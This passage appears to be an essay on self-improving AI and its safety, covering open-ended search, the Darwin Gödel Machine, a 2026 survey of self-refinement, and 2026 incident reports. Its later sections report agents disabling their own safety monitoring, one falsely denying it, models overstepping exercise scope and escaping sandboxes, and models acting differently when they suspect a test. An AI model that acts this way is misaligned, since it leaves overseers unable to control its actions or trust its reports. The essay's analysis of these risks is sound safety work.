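In ordinary machine learning, the reward usually measures directly what the designer wants. Someone who wants an accurate program rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is often a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and this produced human intelligence. It also produced people who want food and sex but use birth control, rather than people who want as many descendants as possible.

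Ecoffet and colleagues argued that this gap can also be valuable, because nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including love, justice and creativity, depends on people having moved beyond what evolution rewarded. Designers of an open-ended search might therefore want their agents to do the same, much as Goertzel hopes that an AI will outgrow its first goals. Most AI safety research aims instead for an agent that keeps to the goals its designers intended.

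The example of evolution is less reassuring than it seems, because the people who judge human values a success are themselves products of evolution. An AI that had moved beyond its makers' intentions might be just as pleased with its own values. Its makers need a reason beyond the history of one species to expect that those values would suit them.

Tight control also has drawbacks. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that both want to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, so they make rapid progress but may also publish the design of a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on and who may know about it, which could prevent both the weapon and the technology. Ecoffet and colleagues don't say how much control between these two extremes a designer should choose.

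Later work mostly recommends practical precautions. The 2025 paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine describes running agents in isolation, with time limits and a record of every change. It also suggests including safety in the score and exploring the use of a component that can check and halt the rest of the system but that the system can't modify. This last idea is close to what Lenat did with Eurisko. Another system, AIDE², keeps a change only after an evaluation that is hidden from it. Liu and colleagues want a new safety review before anyone gives such a program access to outside systems, since a bad change can persist in all later versions.

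These precautions limit the damage a program can do during an experiment, but they don't ensure that it improves in the right direction, because it can pass its tests while getting worse in ways they don't measure. *Hyperagents* warns that people may be unable to keep up with a system that changes itself quickly. It says that keeping the tests and the method of choosing parents fixed is good for safety, but it also calls letting the program change both a promising direction for research. Eurisko's credit-claiming rule is a reason to be wary of letting a program change these.

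### Where improvement has a reliable judge

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, distinguishes two kinds of project by whether a fixed judge remains outside the system. In bounded self-refinement, the system improves by the standard of such a judge. In open-ended self-improvement, which has no fixed outside judge, the system can also change the standard or the mechanism that improves it.

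By this definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded, despite the term "open-ended" in its subtitle. Hyperagents is partly open-ended, since it can rewrite its improvement procedure but not the tests. Before Lenat protected some of its code, Eurisko was more open-ended than either.

Nearly all the papers in the survey concern bounded self-refinement, which companies already use routinely. It works well when the judge is reliable, as in mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues rank judges from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's own opinion of its work. They find that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with better judges. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision improved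 fluency, style and terminology more than accuracy.

A system that can change its own standard has trouble telling whether it has improved. Suppose a program writes essays and scores them for accuracy, then revises the standard to reward length. Its scores rise as it pads each essay. It has improved by its current standard, and it has no other standard to check against. Even a perfect judge of correctness, such as a proof checker, can't determine whether a true theorem was worth proving.

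The survey has some weaknesses. One person classified the papers, the collection is a sample, and only 60 of the papers deal mainly with theory, limits or safety. Companies do the most advanced work and publish only part of it.

Anthropic's later publications are broadly consistent with the survey. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. The company's measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI, though this doesn't rule out a large effect, such as a 1.8-fold speedup. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. These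 problems are very hard, but other people or programs can check the answers, whereas there is no such check on the choice of what a laboratory should study next.

### Small jobs and excessive means

A fixed judge and a narrow job still don't determine how an agent will finish the job. In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during routine programming work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user it hadn't weakened them.

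OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might fix excess zeal but would do much less to stop an agent from trying to evade monitoring. Zeal alone doesn't easily explain the false denial, though the agent may have been mistaken about what it had done.

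One of the two agents ran on GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour with this model as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of incidents could still rise if people give the newer model more than twice as much work.

By June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, listed 25 incidents that involved both deception and "overreach", its term for how far an agent knowingly goes beyond its intended scope. The catalogue concluded that routine monitoring could catch them all, because in none of them had an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. The October cases also make that conclusion less reassuring, because the agents had weakened the monitoring itself.

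Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also overstepped, in a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The exercise had a clear end, which was to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

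In four other incidents, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These figures don't give a useful incident rate, because many of the transcripts came from work in which the model had no chance to do anything similar.

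The company's November tests do give a rate. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a program is supposed to stay inside, and counted how often they used files or login details from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used outside resources |
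|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the new model is also better at finding software flaws. Overreach therefore doesn't have to increase with ability. But 3.1% is still a lot for an agent that works all day. With an independent 3.1% chance of overreaching in each of 100 such situations, it would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once. Ordinary work should offer fewer opportunities to overreach than a deliberately weakened sandbox.

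The tests may also misjudge how the model behaves in real use. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models. In a separate audit, the company found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The true rate of overreach is higher than 3.1% if Mythos 5.2 is more careful when it suspects a test, and lower if it takes more liberties because it thinks nothing is real.
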